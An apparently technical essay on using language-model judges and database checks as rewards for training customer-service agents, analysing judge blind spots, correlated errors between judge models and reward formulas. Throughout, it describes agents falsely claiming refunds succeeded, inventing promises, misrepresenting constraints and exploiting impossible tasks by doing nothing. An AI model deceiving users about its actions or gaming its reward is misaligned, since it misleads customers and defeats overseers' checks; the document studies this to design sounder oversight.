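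The study also evaluated agents without training them on any of these scores, so the agents had no chance to learn what this judge overlooks. Training could raise the 20% false-approval rate.

### Ranking agents is easier than comparing one agent's attempts

When Bodhwani and colleagues ranked agents by their average score from the judge that saw the records, the order closely matched the order by task success. The rank correlation was 0.94, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means no relation. With other judge models, the correlation ranged from 0.84 to 0.94, despite some bias towards models from the judge's own provider.

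Much of this success comes from large differences between the agents, whose success rates ranged from 28% to 87%. The judge put the worse agent ahead in 0.9% of pairs with success rates at least ten points apart, but in 31% of closer pairs (27 of 87). The interval around the 31% is wide, from 11.6% to 50.0%, because many pairs involve the same models. Averaging the scores of four judges gave the same 27 errors in 87, since the judges tended to misorder the same pairs. Leaving the closest calls undecided reduced the error rate to 14.8%, but the judge then ranked at most half of these pairs.

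The result for close pairs matters more for training, which compares attempts by one agent at one task. These attempts share a writing style and come from the same model, and they may differ in a single tool call, so a judge can't use the cues that distinguish a strong model from a weak one. Its mistakes also can't average out, because a training reward scores one conversation, while each agent's place in the ranking is based on about 150. Across individual conversations, the correlation between the judge's score and success was only 0.37.

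The 31% describes agents' averages, so it does not estimate how often the judge would rank two attempts in the wrong order. The AUC of 0.73 is closer to what a developer needs, but it mixes different agents and tasks, so it could well be lower within one training group.

Other judges are also more consistent when ranking agents than when judging individual cases. In *ProactBench* (2026), three language-model judges ranked agents similarly, with pairwise correlations of 0.64 to 0.89. They agreed much less on individual cases, at 0.35 to 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

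### Separating the evidence from the question

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) tested evidence and instructions separately at a simulated refund desk. A program handled each request correctly, and another program then introduced a single fault, such as refunding the wrong amount or skipping the eligibility check. Every faulty run therefore had a correct counterpart. The test set contained 300 faulty and 100 correct runs.

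Mohammadi compared pairs of runs that differed in only one fault, subtracting the share of correct runs that a judge flagged from the share of faulty runs it flagged. If flagging means withholding approval, this difference is the gap in approval rates that drives learning. The share of faulty runs flagged can mislead on its own. On four types of fault that left the final reply unchanged, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge that read only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of faulty runs, but it flagged exactly as many of the correct ones, so it had not detected the faults.

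In a follow-up, the same model judged these faults with each combination of evidence and instruction:

| Evidence | Told to judge the reply | Told to check each step |
|---|---|---|
| Request and reply only | 0 | About 0 |
| Every step | 0.69 | 1.00 |

Under both instructions, the judge detected these faults only when it could see the steps, and it then flagged every wrong amount and every skipped eligibility check. Telling it to check each step helped it catch less obvious faults, such as looking up the order again instead of reading the refund policy. This supports the explanation that evidence caused at least part of the difference at Amazon, although a small simulated refund desk is much simpler than τ²-bench.

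### What the judge still misses

A judge with the records also reads the agent's account of what it did, and may accept it as true. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* tested five judge models on 295 conversations from τ²-bench. The judges had to distinguish true claims of success from false ones, as in the first and second kettle attempts. They read the full transcripts under several prompts, including one with a checklist and one that told them to go turn by turn. None reached an AUC above 0.65, even with the full task specification. Whatever the outcome, judges rated the likelihood of completion 0.27 to 0.36 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, when a conversation contained confident phrases such as "has been processed".

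Mohammadi's judge did much better on hidden procedural faults, probably because each fault broke a short written procedure. On τ²-bench, a task can fail even when every tool call succeeds, because the agent changed the wrong item or left one out. Even at the refund desk, the judge rarely compared the agent's reply with the log. In one type of fault, the agent did everything correctly but added one of four invented promises. The judge caught the promise about a voucher in all 8 cases, but caught the other three only once in 42 cases. In one run, the agent claimed to have cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the records. The judge checked all six steps, found them correct and approved the run.

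Omissions are hard to catch for a related reason. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that language models were poor at naming what had been deleted from a document, even when they were given both the original and the shortened copy. A judge usually has a harder task because it has no complete version to compare with. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found a similar weakness in judges of clinical notes, and points out that an omission, unlike a false statement, leaves no text for the judge to cite. Listing the required items in advance helps because the judge can then look for each one.

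Bodhwani and colleagues give an example from τ²-bench. A customer wanted all his pending T-shirt orders changed to purple, size small, with a V-neck. The agent reported that both changes were complete, and 12 of its 13 tool calls were correct, but it had not changed one of the orders. The judge that saw the records gave the agent 7 out of 7. The missing change would have been easier to see if the judge had been told to list every pending order and find a successful change for each.

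The agents' natural failures may be harder to detect than artificial ones. Mohammadi had the 14-billion-parameter model handle 60 requests itself, and a program found 13 failures, in all of which the agent stopped too early. The judge that checked every step flagged only 6 of them. In the other 7, the agent had only looked up the order and then written a reply that read like a solution. The judge that saw only the reply flagged 11 of the 13, but it also flagged 18 of the 47 runs that the program had passed.

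The judge also adds time and computation to every episode. Mohammadi's judge took 10.4 seconds per run on one workstation. At that speed, judging eight attempts at each of the 165 τ-bench tasks would take about 3.8 hours. A developer can run many judges in parallel, but still has to pay for the computation. Taking the majority vote of three judgments tripled the time without a measurable improvement, because any mistake usually appeared in all three.

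### Full transcript, tool log or matched claims

Suppose the log for the second kettle attempt contains these entries:

1. Order lookup: kettle found, paid by card.
2. Exchange: successful, replacement order created.
3. Refund of 25 dollars to the card: error, payment service unavailable.

The agent then writes, "Your replacement is on its way, and I've refunded 25 dollars to your card."

The full transcript contains everything a judge needs, including whether the customer agreed to the exchange or changed the request halfway through. But the judge reads the false claim after the error and may give the claim more weight than the error.

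Without the agent's messages, the judge sees only the customer's requests and the tool results, so a confident closing message can't sway it. But in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, judges with only this evidence also had an AUC of 0.65 or lower. On AppWorld, where agents write no closing message, judges that read the sequence of calls did worse, with an AUC of 0.54. They tended to take a long series of actions as a sign of success. A judge without the agent's messages also can't tell the second kettle attempt from the honest third one, because their logs are identical.

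A third option is to match each claim to the result that should support it. The checklist in *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) has the judge find the relevant tool call, confirm that it returned the right kind of data and then check that the data support the claim. For the kettle, the judge should do the same for each part of the goal:

| Item to check | Log entry | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Claim: the replacement is on its way | 2 | Supported |
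| Claim: 25 dollars refunded to the card | 3 | Contradicted |
| Goal: kettle exchanged | 2 | Met |
| Goal: 25 dollars refunded to the card | 3 | Not met |

The judge should assess separately whether the agent's claims are true and whether the goals were met, because the two checks catch different failures. *ParaAgent* (2026) makes this distinction in its scoring. It counts an honest report of a failed call as faithful but gives it no credit for completing the task. It also counts an answer that makes no claims about tool results as faithful, so an agent rewarded only for faithfulness could earn the reward by making no claims. If the reward depended only on the goals, an agent that lied about a failed call would score the same as one that reported it honestly.

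The next table compares the three kinds of evidence on variations of the task, assuming that the matching judge checks both lists and makes no mistakes.

| What happened | Full transcript | Requests and tool results only | Claims and goals matched to results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund failed, agent claims success | Error visible, but the claim may win approval | Finds the missing refund, not the lie | Finds both |
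| Refund failed, agent admits it | Finds the missing refund and the honest report | Same verdict as for the lie | Finds both |
| Agent never tried the refund or mentioned it | May overlook the omission | May overlook the omission | Finds no entry for the refund |
| Everything done, but agent invents a longer warranty | Often misses the invention | Cannot see it | Finds no entry for the warranty |

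A program can check part of the judge's work. *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026) requires a model that declares an operation complete to cite the place in the record that proves it. If the place doesn't exist or the answer is malformed, the system treats completion as unknown. This stops the judge from inventing evidence, but the judge can still cite a real entry that doesn't support its claim. For example, it might cite entry 3 as proof of the refund and overlook the word "error". In this case, another program could require an entry to have a status of success before accepting it as proof.

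Agents may respond to claim matching by becoming vague. "You're all set" mentions neither the exchange nor the refund, but the customer will think it covers both. The judge's instructions should define such a sentence as a claim that every request is complete.

Comparing claims with tool calls can work in practice. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that told a new employee that the handbook was attached to a welcome email. The study's language-model judge generally caught such cases, and it caught this one because the tool call contained no attachment. But Mohammadi did not test a separate check of the reply, so it is uncertain how many of the invented promises at the refund desk would have been caught by line-by-line matching.

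Sometimes the log doesn't show whether the task succeeded. The refund tool might return "request accepted", and the payment service might reject the refund a minute later. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes judges that use their own tools to look for missing evidence before they decide. Such a judge could check the payment record for the kettle once the refund has had time to settle. It should have permission to read the records but not to change them.

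## Choosing models for the agent, the user and the judge

Even when a judge can read every record, its interpretation depends on which model is judging. The same model can act as agent, user and judge, as Llama-3-8B-Instruct did in the booking experiment by Williams and colleagues. The judge may then favour the agent's writing because it resembles the judge's own, and it may accept a wrong action as right because it makes the same mistakes as the agent.

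Suppose the customer paid for the kettle partly with a gift card, and the shop's rules require refunds to go to the gift card first. In three of four attempts, the agent overlooks this rule and refunds 25 dollars to the bank card. In the fourth, it refunds the gift card. A judge that overlooks the same rule finds a successful bank card refund in three of the logs and none in the other, so the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0. Each wrong attempt gets an advantage of +0.25 and the right one gets −0.75. Giving the judge access to the records doesn't prevent this, because the records of the wrong attempts show the bank card refund it wrongly expects.

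A judge's liking for the agent's style does less damage when each attempt is compared with its group's average. If the judge adds half a point to every attempt, the average also rises by half a point and the advantages stay the same. The bonus matters when some attempts get more of it than others, because training then moves the agent's writing towards whatever the judge likes. It also matters when the reward is a yes or no, since half a point can lift a borderline failure over the threshold.

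### Preference for a familiar style

The tendency of a model to overrate its own writing is called self-preference. It can extend to other models in the same family, meaning models from one developer or built on one base model. Bodhwani and colleagues measured it with the judges that read the records of their customer-service agents. They took the average difference between the scores of two judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and compared it for Claude agents and all other agents:

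(Opus − GPT, for Claude agents) − (Opus − GPT, for other agents) = 0.75 points out of 7

Subtracting the second difference removes any general difference in harshness. That difference was large here, as GPT-5.5 gave scores about 0.8 points lower. A second pair of judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4, produced a similar figure of 0.67. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 ranked the agents in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.92.

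Bodhwani and colleagues interpret the 0.75 as evidence that the Claude judge overrates Claude agents. The figure would be the same if GPT-5.5 underrated them, and the published rankings give some support to that explanation. The two configurations of Claude Opus 4.6 completed the most tasks, but the Claude judge ranked them fourth and sixth, behind three GPT configurations, and GPT-5.5 ranked them ninth and eighth. Both judges therefore ranked these agents too low, and the Claude judge made the smaller error.

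Whichever judge is at fault, a shift of this size can change the outcome when a developer turns scores into approvals. With a threshold of 5, an episode that scores 4.5 fails, but it passes if the score is 0.75 points higher.

### Mistakes that models share

Two accurate models often agree because both are right, so *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models pick the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both get wrong. In one collection, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. In another, with 349 models and 12,032 questions that usually had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

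With accuracy held constant, models from the same company agreed on their errors more often than models from different companies, by 2.2 percentage points in the first collection and 6.6 in the second. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average also agreed more often than two average models, by about 13.5 points in the first collection and 5.0 in the second. Models from different companies can still make very similar errors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

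Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the key for marking the other models. This judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own family, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. The judge in the gift card example makes both errors, since it approves the agent's work when the agent shares its mistake and penalises the agent for avoiding it.

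*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, by Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), measures similarity with a score called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement):

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the observed agreement between two models' answers, and c_exp is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies. Two models that are each right on 80% of yes/no questions would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% by chance. If they agree on 84%, κ is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. A κ of 0 means that the models agree as often as chance predicts, and 1 means that they always agree.

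Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, and the correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84. Part of this correlation arises because capable judges resemble other capable models, which deserve higher scores. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama was right 51% of the time on the multiple-choice version of the questions and Qwen2.5-7B only 41%.

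The result is a correlation, and because the judges read free text, a familiar style may account for some of it. Goel and colleagues point out that showing causation would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable.

### What a second judge adds

A developer might ask two judges and reward the agent only if both approve. Suppose each wrongly approves 20% of failed episodes. If their errors are independent, both approve 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of failures. If each judge has error rate p and the errors have correlation ρ, the share that both approve is

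p² + ρp(1 − p)

If each judge alone approves 20% of failures and their errors have a correlation of 0.7, both approve 0.04 + 0.7 × 0.16 = 15.2% of failures. The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared errors. The second judge therefore removes fewer than a quarter of the first judge's false approvals.

Requiring two approvals also costs some completed episodes. If each judge approves 90% of those, and the correlation is the same as for failures, the result is:

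| | Failed episodes approved | Completed episodes approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 20% | 90% | 0.70 |
| Two judges, independent errors | 4% | 81% | 0.77 |
| Two judges, error correlation 0.7 | 15.2% | 87.3% | 0.72 |

The second judge doubles the computation for judging and, with correlated errors, widens the gap that drives learning by only 0.02.

Training may raise the 15.2%. If both judges overlook the gift card rule, every failure of that kind earns the full reward, so the agent will produce more of them. Random judging errors would not steer the agent towards any particular kind of failure.

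### Judges from different companies

Research from 2026 suggests that a change of company buys less independence than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families. They decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as correct. Kohli expressed the panel's size in effective votes, the number of independent judges that would carry the same information:

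effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Nine judges with an average error correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind would not raise that number above 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6. All nine agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

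Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of votes to 1.9, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items. Asking all nine judges to reason step by step before answering raised the correlation between their errors to 0.46.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, ran a comparable test in which newer models picked the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Each judge made only about 30 errors, so the correlation is a rough estimate (95% interval 0.42 to 0.68). The correlation barely changed after adjusting for the difficulty of the pairs, as measured by weaker judges, which suggests that the frontier judges don't share errors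 only because some pairs are hard for every model.

The benefit of choosing another family varies by task. *SynthAVE*, which used language models to check labels for online shop products, found a larger benefit than the other two papers:

| Source | Judges | Error correlation, same family | Error correlation, different families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| *SynthAVE* (2026) | 21 configurations | 0.53 | 0.34 |
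| Hossain and colleagues | 6 frontier models | 0.40 | 0.42 |

These results don't establish that different families make more similar errors than they used to, because the tasks and the models both changed between studies. The evidence for a trend comes from Goel and colleagues, who sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy, and the high correlation among the newest models fits this pattern. If it continues, judges will become more alike as they improve.

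Averaging four judges left the error rate on close pairs of agents unchanged at 31%, which Bodhwani and colleagues also blame on shared errors. But another count in their paper, covering five scores that include one from the simulated shopper without the records, suggests that the errors overlap only partly. Of the close pairs, 60 were misordered by at least one score but only 4 by all five. When two scores are compared, on average 40% of the pairs that at least one got wrong were wrong in both, compared with the roughly 20% expected by chance. Shared errors probably explain only part of why averaging failed.

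### Strength compared with independence

A stronger judge can be the better choice even if its errors closely resemble those of other strong judges. The average accuracies and correlations from Hossain and colleagues allow a rough calculation of how often two judges would both prefer the worse response. When the judges have different error rates p₁ and p₂, the formula becomes

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

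| Pair of judges | Error rates | Error correlation | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two frontier models from different companies | 8% and 8% | 0.56 | 4.8% |
| Two small open-weight models | 34% and 34% | 0.20 | 16.0% |
| One of each | 8% and 34% | 0.07 | 3.6% |

The small models' errors are much more independent, but both are wrong twice as often as a single frontier model. Pairing a frontier judge with a small one gives the fewest joint errors, but requiring both to approve would reject many good responses because of the small judge's mistakes. On a second dataset, on response safety, the frontier models were right only 71% of the time and the small ones 65%, so a judge that is strong on one task may have little advantage on another.

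General ability doesn't fully predict skill at judging. Bodhwani and colleagues also ran three of their judge models as agents on the customer-service tasks. GPT-5.4 completed the fewest, 77%, but its scores ranked the agents as well as any other judge's, correlating at 0.94 with task success. GPT-5.5 completed 84%, but its scores correlated with task success at only 0.84.

### What training experiments show

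The evidence above is about judging fixed answers, but in reinforcement learning the agent adapts to the judge. There is less evidence for that setting, and most of it concerns model strength.

*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* trained a user model to predict what a person would say next, using the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen model as the starting point and as the judge. Before training, the small judge's scores correlated above 0.5 with Claude-4.5-Opus's on both criteria used for the reward. With reasoning, the trained model's reward rose to about 1.8 out of 2, but people never preferred its lines to the real ones, whereas they had preferred the untrained model's 36.5% of the time. Moderate agreement with a strong judge before training therefore didn't stop the model from learning tricks that earned high scores from the small judge. The tricks worked less well on Claude, but the paper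 gives no figure for the difference, and the experiment doesn't show whether a model trained against Claude would have found other tricks.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) did vary the judge during reinforcement learning. Models trained against judges that answered without reasoning earned steadily more reward from those judges, but their scores from a separate, gold-standard judge began to fall. Training against judges that reasoned produced models with higher gold-standard scores, and longer reasoning raised those scores further, though the gold-standard judge may have weaknesses of its own. These results are compatible with Kohli's finding that reasoning makes judges' errors more alike, because reasoning can improve a single judge while reducing the benefit of adding a second.

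Some evidence on similarity comes from training on fixed labels. Goel and colleagues used models with 1 to 3 billion parameters to label examples for models with 7 to 9 billion. Over 15 tasks, the larger models' accuracy rose by 7.4 points on average, and rose more where the two models had been less similar. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 with the difference in accuracy held constant. Training on fixed labels does not let a model find its supervisor's weak points by trial and error, so these results probably understate the risk from similarity in reinforcement learning.

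None of these experiments changed the judge's model family while keeping its strength the same. The argument for training against a judge from another family is an inference from how judges evaluate fixed answers.

### Comparing the choices

| Choice | What it helps with | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Judge from another family | Preference for the agent's style, some shared errors | Errors common to most strong models |
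| Rotating pool of judges | Tricks that fool only one judge | Tricks that fool the whole pool |
| Stronger judge | False approvals in general | Weaknesses that the agent finds during training |
| Evidence that no language model produced | Errors in how models read a case | Anything that nobody thought to record or check |

If a developer can change the judge in only one way, choosing a model that is better at the task probably helps more than choosing an equally strong one from a different family. Developers can often do both, because the agent in training is usually smaller than the best available judge, and a stronger judge can then come from a different company at no extra cost.

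A rotating pool, unlike a vote, assigns one judge at random to each group of attempts. Suppose a certain phrase always fools one of four judges and never fools the others. A failed episode containing the phrase would earn 1 if that judge scored every group, but 0.25 on average with rotation. Rotation doesn't help with the gift card mistake if all four judges make it. The same judge should score every attempt in a group, because otherwise a difference in harshness would look like a difference in quality. With judges as far apart as Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the scores of two identical attempts could differ by almost a point.

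Copies of one model make a poor panel of judges. Hossain and colleagues trained two Qwen judges that differed only in the random seed. The two judges' errors had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Adding the second copy to a panel raised the panel's effective votes by only 0.11.

The model that plays the user should be chosen separately, even if it doesn't judge success. When Bodhwani and colleagues replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5.4 as the customer, the success rate of one set of Claude agents fell from 32% to 21% on the same tasks. The judge ranked the wider set of agents about as accurately with GPT-5.4 as the customer (0.93) as with Claude (0.94), which suggests that GPT-5.4 was a harder customer for all the agents and that Claude agents had no advantage with a Claude customer. Rotating the user model could guard against the overfitting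 to one customer that Zeng and colleagues observed. But it also gives the agent a chance to recognise which model it is talking to and adapt, as the therapy-talk agent did with gullible users.

Evidence that doesn't come from a language model has the best chance of catching errors that the models share. A payment record showing 25 dollars credited to the bank card stays the same however a model interprets the shop's rules. But someone still has to specify that the money should have gone to the gift card. If a model from the agent's family writes that specification, it may also overlook the rule, and a program that checks the record against the specification will then approve the wrong refund every time.

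## Combining the verdict with a check of the database

A state check can pass the wrong refund if its specification is wrong, and a simulated user can approve a refund that never happened if it relies on the agent's claim. These errors have different causes, so a developer who records both results for every episode can use each to find errors in the other. In this section, s is 1 if the state check passes and 0 if it fails, and u is 1 if the simulated user declares success and 0 otherwise.

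| Check | Verdict | Usual meaning | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 1 | u = 1 | The exchange and refund went through, and the customer knows it | The task required no change, and the agent falsely claimed to have made one |
| s = 1 | u = 0 | The agent did the task but explained it badly, or correctly refused a request | The check ignores something the customer needed, such as a delivery date |
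| s = 0 | u = 1 | The agent made a false claim or talked the customer into store credit | The agent reached an acceptable outcome that the check doesn't list |
| s = 0 | u = 0 | The agent failed, and the customer noticed | The simulated user gave wrong details, or nobody could complete the task |

Approved failures (s = 0, u = 1) deserve the most attention because they include the agent's successful deceptions and the check's worst mistakes. Rejected failures are mainly worth reading when every attempt at a task ends in one, which suggests that the task is broken.

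There can be too many disagreements to read them all. The model playing an ordinary shopper disagreed with the benchmark in more than half of the 150 conversations that Bodhwani and colleagues also showed to people. A developer can first set aside the approved failures in which the agent claims to have taken an action but the log has no successful call for it, since their cause is clear. A person needs to read the remaining approved failures to determine whether the simulated customer drifted towards store credit or the check should have accepted the outcome.

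### Six reward rules on one group of attempts

Suppose the agent tries the kettle task eight times. It completes the task three times, and the customer approves in two of those attempts. In another three attempts, the refund fails but the agent claims success and the customer approves. In the last two, the refund fails, the agent admits it and the customer doesn't approve. The table gives the advantage for each kind of attempt, before any scaling.

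| Reward | Done, approved (2) | Done, rejected (1) | Failed, approved (3) | Failed, rejected (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only: u | +0.375 | −0.625 | +0.375 | −0.625 |
| State check only: s | +0.625 | +0.625 | −0.375 | −0.375 |
| Weighted sum: 0.7s + 0.3u | +0.55 | +0.25 | −0.15 | −0.45 |
| Product: s × u | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Gated: s × (0.7 + 0.3u) | +0.6625 | +0.3625 | −0.3375 | −0.3375 |
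| Gated, minus 0.5 for a contradicted claim | +0.85 | +0.55 | −0.65 | −0.15 |

With the weighted sum, for example, the four kinds of attempt earn rewards of 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0. The average reward over the eight attempts is (2 × 1 + 0.7 + 3 × 0.3 + 0) / 8 = 0.45, and subtracting it from each reward gives the advantages in the table.

The verdict alone gives a false success the same advantage as a real one. The weighted sum gives false successes a negative advantage, but it still rewards lying once the refund call has failed. At that point the agent can usually affect only u, and a false claim earns 0.3 more than an admission. Changing the weights changes the size of this bonus but doesn't remove it, as long as u has a positive weight and the customer approves more lies than admissions.

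Multiplying the verdict by the database check removes the bonus but lets the simulated user veto a completed task. An agent that correctly refuses a forbidden refund but annoys the customer then earns 0, the same as an agent that issues the refund. The gated rule still gives a failed task 0 regardless of the verdict, but it gives a completed task at least 0.7, and as much as 0.3 more depending on the verdict.

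An experiment in *OpenReward* (2025) supports gating, though on a different problem. The researchers trained a model to judge answers with the help of tools, and its reward combined the accuracy of the judgement with a bonus for choosing the right tools. When the model earned the bonus only for correct judgements, doubling the bonus's weight made little difference. When it could earn the bonus even with a wrong judgement, it learned to search excessively. The experiment is only an analogy for the kettle agent, because the bonus rewarded tool use rather than a customer's approval.

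The gated rule still gives a lying agent and an honest one the same reward after a failure. The rule in the last row of the table therefore subtracts 0.5 whenever the agent claims something that the records contradict. The four kinds of attempt now earn 1, 0.7, −0.5 and 0, so admitting a failure earns more than hiding it. The penalty also applies to completed tasks, so an agent that issues the refund and invents a longer warranty earns 0.5 instead of 1. To apply the penalty, the developer needs a judge that matches claims to log entries, and such judges make errors.

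### Why a small weight can have a large effect

Algorithms that divide advantages by the group's standard deviation can cancel the weights. Suppose all eight attempts fail and the customer approves three false claims. With the weighted sum, the advantages are +0.1875 for those three attempts and −0.1125 for the rest. Dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.145, turns them into +1.29 and −0.77. The verdict alone would produce the same values, so on tasks that the agent can't yet do, the weight of 0.3 doesn't reduce the effect of false approvals.

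With the gated rule, every advantage in this group is zero, so the agent learns nothing from it. Adding the penalty reverses the signs, giving the false claims an advantage of −1.29 and the honest admissions +0.77. This teaches the agent to be honest even before it can do the task, but it also gives a positive advantage to an agent that gave up early and said so.

The same magnification occurs when the agent nearly always succeeds. If all eight attempts complete the task and the customer approves six, the gated rule produces scaled advantages of +0.58 and −1.73, although the rewards differ by only 0.3. The whole training signal for that group then comes from the verdict. If the customer approved the six because the agent flattered it, training would increase flattery, but it would not favour flattery over doing the task. Dividing by a fixed number instead of the group's standard deviation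 would keep the verdict's influence small.

### When the correct outcome is no change

When the agent should refuse a request, the gate can reward lying more than refusing. Suppose a customer asks only for a refund that the shop's rules forbid, so the database should stay unchanged. An agent that explains the refusal to a disappointed customer has s = 1 and u = 0, and receives a reward of 0.7. An agent that changes nothing but falsely says the refund is on its way also has s = 1, and because the customer approves, it receives a reward of 1.

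The product makes this worse because it gives the lie 1 and the honest refusal 0. With the weighted sum and the penalty of 0.5, the lie gets 0.5 and the refusal gets 0.7. If the customer approves every lie and rejects every honest refusal, the average penalty for lying has to exceed 0.3, the weight on the verdict, so a penalty of 0.5 is enough only if the judge catches more than 60% of the false claims.

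Such tasks are common in τ-bench. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks were impossible by design, such as changing a ticket that allows no changes. An agent that returns only empty responses passes all of these tasks, so it scores 38% on the airline tasks, higher than the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o.

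A weak agent in training could exploit this. If it completes 30% of the airline tasks, it would earn more from the state check by never calling a tool that changes anything. Refusal tasks therefore need a second condition, such as that the agent looked up the booking and told the customer why the change was impossible. Checking this condition requires the log and the messages, because the final database doesn't show whether it was met.

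### Other errors of state checks

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes τ-bench's scoring as a rigorous, deterministic measure of whether the agent executed the correct sequence of actions. A deterministic check can still give the same wrong answer every time. Different sequences can also produce the same final database, even if one skipped a required confirmation.

Zhu and colleagues recommend three properties for a state check:

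- The list of accepted end states should include every outcome that a successful agent could reach.
- The check should cover parts of the environment that the task should leave alone.
- The correct state should be complex enough that a trivial or random change is unlikely to produce it.

The first two recommendations conflict in practice. Suppose the customer agreed to a blue kettle because the white one was out of stock. Comparing the whole database with a single target wrongly fails an agent that ordered the blue kettle, but correctly fails one that also cancelled the customer's toaster order. Checking only for a replacement kettle and a $25 refund passes both agents. A better check would accept any listed substitute in the kettle order and require everything else to match the target exactly.

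A check that requires an exact match still needs some exceptions. Zeng and colleagues leave automatically assigned record numbers and timestamps out of the comparison, because these can differ between two correct attempts. Free text, such as a note on an order, needs a looser comparison. *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks, allows differences in wording and detail but rejects invented facts, missing values and text whose main subject is unclear.

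If a full comparison isn't practical, simpler tests can catch some side effects. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (Arora, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) describes a training environment at Uber that counts records before and after each episode, so that an agent can't earn the reward by creating extra ones. The environment also checks whether any field has a value the task forbids.

The database doesn't record information that the agent only tells the user, so τ-bench also searches the agent's messages for required text. But a search for "25" passes both "I've refunded 25 dollars" and "I couldn't refund the 25 dollars". Zhu and colleagues advise developers to handle negation and to prevent agents from passing by listing every possible answer. In 2% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 3.6% of its shop tasks, an agent could pass by printing the entire database.

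Arora and colleagues report that when the reward depended only on the outcome, the agent misrepresented a constraint to the customer in about 40% of the rewarded episodes, even though it had reached the right state. About 3.8% of episodes contained fabrications. The case study that the paper cites for details doesn't give the number of episodes or explain how they were classified, so the 40% is only a rough indication. It still supports adding a check of the agent's claims to a reward based on the database.

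### How τ²-bench combines its checks

Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) offer five criteria in τ²-bench, and each task can use a different selection of them.

| Criterion | What it examines | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Database check | Whether the final database matches the expected one | Fails a valid alternative |
| Status assertions | Whether stated conditions hold at the end, such as a working phone connection | Passes a harmful change that no condition mentions |
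| Communication check | Whether the agent's messages contain the required information | Passes a sentence that denies the information |
| Natural-language assertions | Whether the conversation fits a statement such as "the agent diagnosed the cause of the issue" | Depends on the judging model |
| Action matching | Whether each expected tool call occurred | Fails a different but valid route |

A task generator can rule out some of these errors, as it does for the telecom tasks. Each task combines small faults, such as a phone in airplane mode, with the actions that fix them and conditions that test for the fix. A program applies the faults and then the fixes, and confirms that the conditions hold only once every fix is in place, so an agent that does nothing can't pass. Barres and colleagues produced 2,285 tasks this way and used 114 in the benchmark.

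An error by the simulated user can also make the state check fail. Barres and colleagues found errors by the simulated user in 40% of conversations on the original shop tasks, and critical errors in 12%. In the telecom tasks, where the user has tools and can read its own phone's status, the figures were 16% and 6%. If the kettle customer gives the wrong order number and the agent changes that order, a reward of 0 penalises the agent for following the request.

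The checks that determine the score have changed since the benchmark's release. *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) compares two versions of the software. In the October 2025 version, the shop and airline scores multiply the database check by the communication check. In the March 2026 version, 112 of the 114 shop tasks combine the database check with natural-language assertions that a language model judges, although only 40 of these tasks contain any assertions. The newer version also changes the expected actions or the customer's instructions in some shop and airline tasks but keeps the same task ID numbers. Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable, and a developer who upgrades during training would change the reward.

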